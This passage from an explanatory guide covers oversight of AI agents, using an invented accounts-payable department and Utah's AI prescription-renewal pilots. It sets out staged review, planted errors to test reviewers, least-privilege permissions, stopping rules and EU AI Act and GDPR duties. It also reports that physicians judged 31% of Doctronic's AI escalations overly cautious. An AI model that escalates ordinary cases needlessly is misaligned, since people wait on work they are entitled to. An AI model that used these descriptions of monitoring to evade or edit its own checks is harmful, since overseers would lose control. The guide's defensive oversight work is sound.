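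Agreement also depends on how people count it. A third company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 191 common medicines. In its first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Counting renewals that only a second physician supported raises the figure to 97%. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the score. A fair count would also send some of the approved cases to a second reviewer. The reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, and the state has begun an independent review.

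Doctors also disagreed about what the work requires. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that each refill requires reassessment, because a patient might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Both may be right, since the company described common practice and the board described the standard. An AI that matches common practice could therefore have a high agreement rate and still skip the reassessment. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after it began, and called for its suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more in future.

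Success in one stage can also encourage people to widen the task. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello warns that one approval can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than people first intended. The invented department could guard against this by restarting at the first stage whenever it adds a type of invoice or changes the model or procedure:

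| Stage | Oversight | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| First 300 invoices | A clerk approves every payment | At most two wrong payments proposed, and no forbidden change attempted |
| Next 1,000 | A clerk reviews each payment during the two-day hold | At most ten wrong payments, and a clerk finds most of the planted errors |
| Afterwards | 149 random cases a month, plus every payment to a new account | None: this stage continues for as long as the agent works |

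### Ownership, permissions and escalation

An inferred procedure has no natural owner. The analyst who derived it moves on to another project, the clerks never wrote it, and the software company doesn't know the work. The department should name one owner, such as the accounts payable manager, who approves every version, decides what to do about new exceptions and is responsible for the results. The owner needs time for this and the authority to stop the agent, and her bonus should not depend on how many hours the agent saves.

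A contract can assign the same responsibilities to an outside company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and maintaining its system. The company must report each month how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what complaints it received. Patients keep their right to sue, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

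Least-privilege access means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. In the invented department, the agent can read invoices, orders and deliveries, create payments of up to €2,000 and add entries to the clerks' queue. It cannot edit supplier records, its own instructions, its logs or the software that checks it. Someone should review the permissions every quarter, because people often add one to solve an urgent problem and forget to remove it.

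Escalation rules determine when the agent must hand a case to a person. Legion's AI must do so if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a human. The last condition is useful because it doesn't depend on the AI recognising anything medical. A supplier should likewise be able to reach a clerk by asking for one.

Each escalated case needs a named person to handle it and a deadline, or it will sit in a queue while the supplier waits. If the queue grows, managers may want the agent to escalate less. Doctronic's physicians considered 31% of its AI's escalations overly cautious, and the company said it could tune the system to approve more. Before making such a change, an organisation should check which justified escalations the change would also remove.

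### When to stop and when to observe again

The owner should write the stopping rules before anyone depends on the agent. The numbers below are suggestions for the invented department.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent makes or attempts one forbidden change | Stop the agent at once |
| A month's sample of 149 contains four wrong payments | Stop the agent and look for a common cause |
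| A reviewer finds fewer than half of the planted errors | Return to approval before payment, with a second reviewer |
| Reviews are more than two days late | Stop new payments until the clerks catch up |
| The agent hands back more than 88 ordinary invoices in a month | Keep it running, but find out what has changed |

The second rule balances missed problems against false alarms. A reviewer who catches every error would find four or more in about 6% of months if the true error rate is 1%, and in 94% of months if it is 5%. If she misses half of them, the rule will often fail to trigger, which is another reason to plant errors.

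If the department stops the agent, 720 invoices a month still need paying. The department should practise working without the agent for a day every few months, to check that the clerks still have the access and skills to take over.

Events such as a new finance system, a change in approval rules, a previously unreported exception, or the departure of an experienced clerk call for new observation as well as a correction. If possible, an analyst should interview the departing clerk before she leaves. When the procedure's six-month limit expires, the owner can begin with a small study, such as ten recordings and a few interviews. The recordings must show clerks at work, not the agent. A new AI model alone is no reason to record again, because the work has not changed.

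### Legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act also mentions automation bias by name.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them beyond their original date of 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

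| Rule | Applies from | Bearing on office agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: measures to support staff's AI literacy | Already applies | Covers people who operate an agent at work |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Fields such as employment, education and access to essential services |
| AI Act: high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Rarely relevant to office work |
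| GDPR: limits on fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Already applies | Could protect a job applicant or a benefit recipient |
| California's SB 947 on automated discipline and dismissal | 1 July 2027 | Applies if the agent's records help to judge workers |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both new high-risk dates, and Data Protection Report (2026) confirms that the postponement covers organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it. Paying suppliers is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, so the invented department's agent would probably fall outside these duties. An AI system that evaluated the clerks' performance or decided whether to reclaim welfare payments could fall within them.

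Token human approval may not satisfy the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it in deciding about a customer. An employer that has a manager approve hundreds of an agent's decisions a day could face a similar argument.

Permission from one authority may also leave other laws in place. Utah can suspend some of its own rules for a pilot, but the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state cannot waive federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all.
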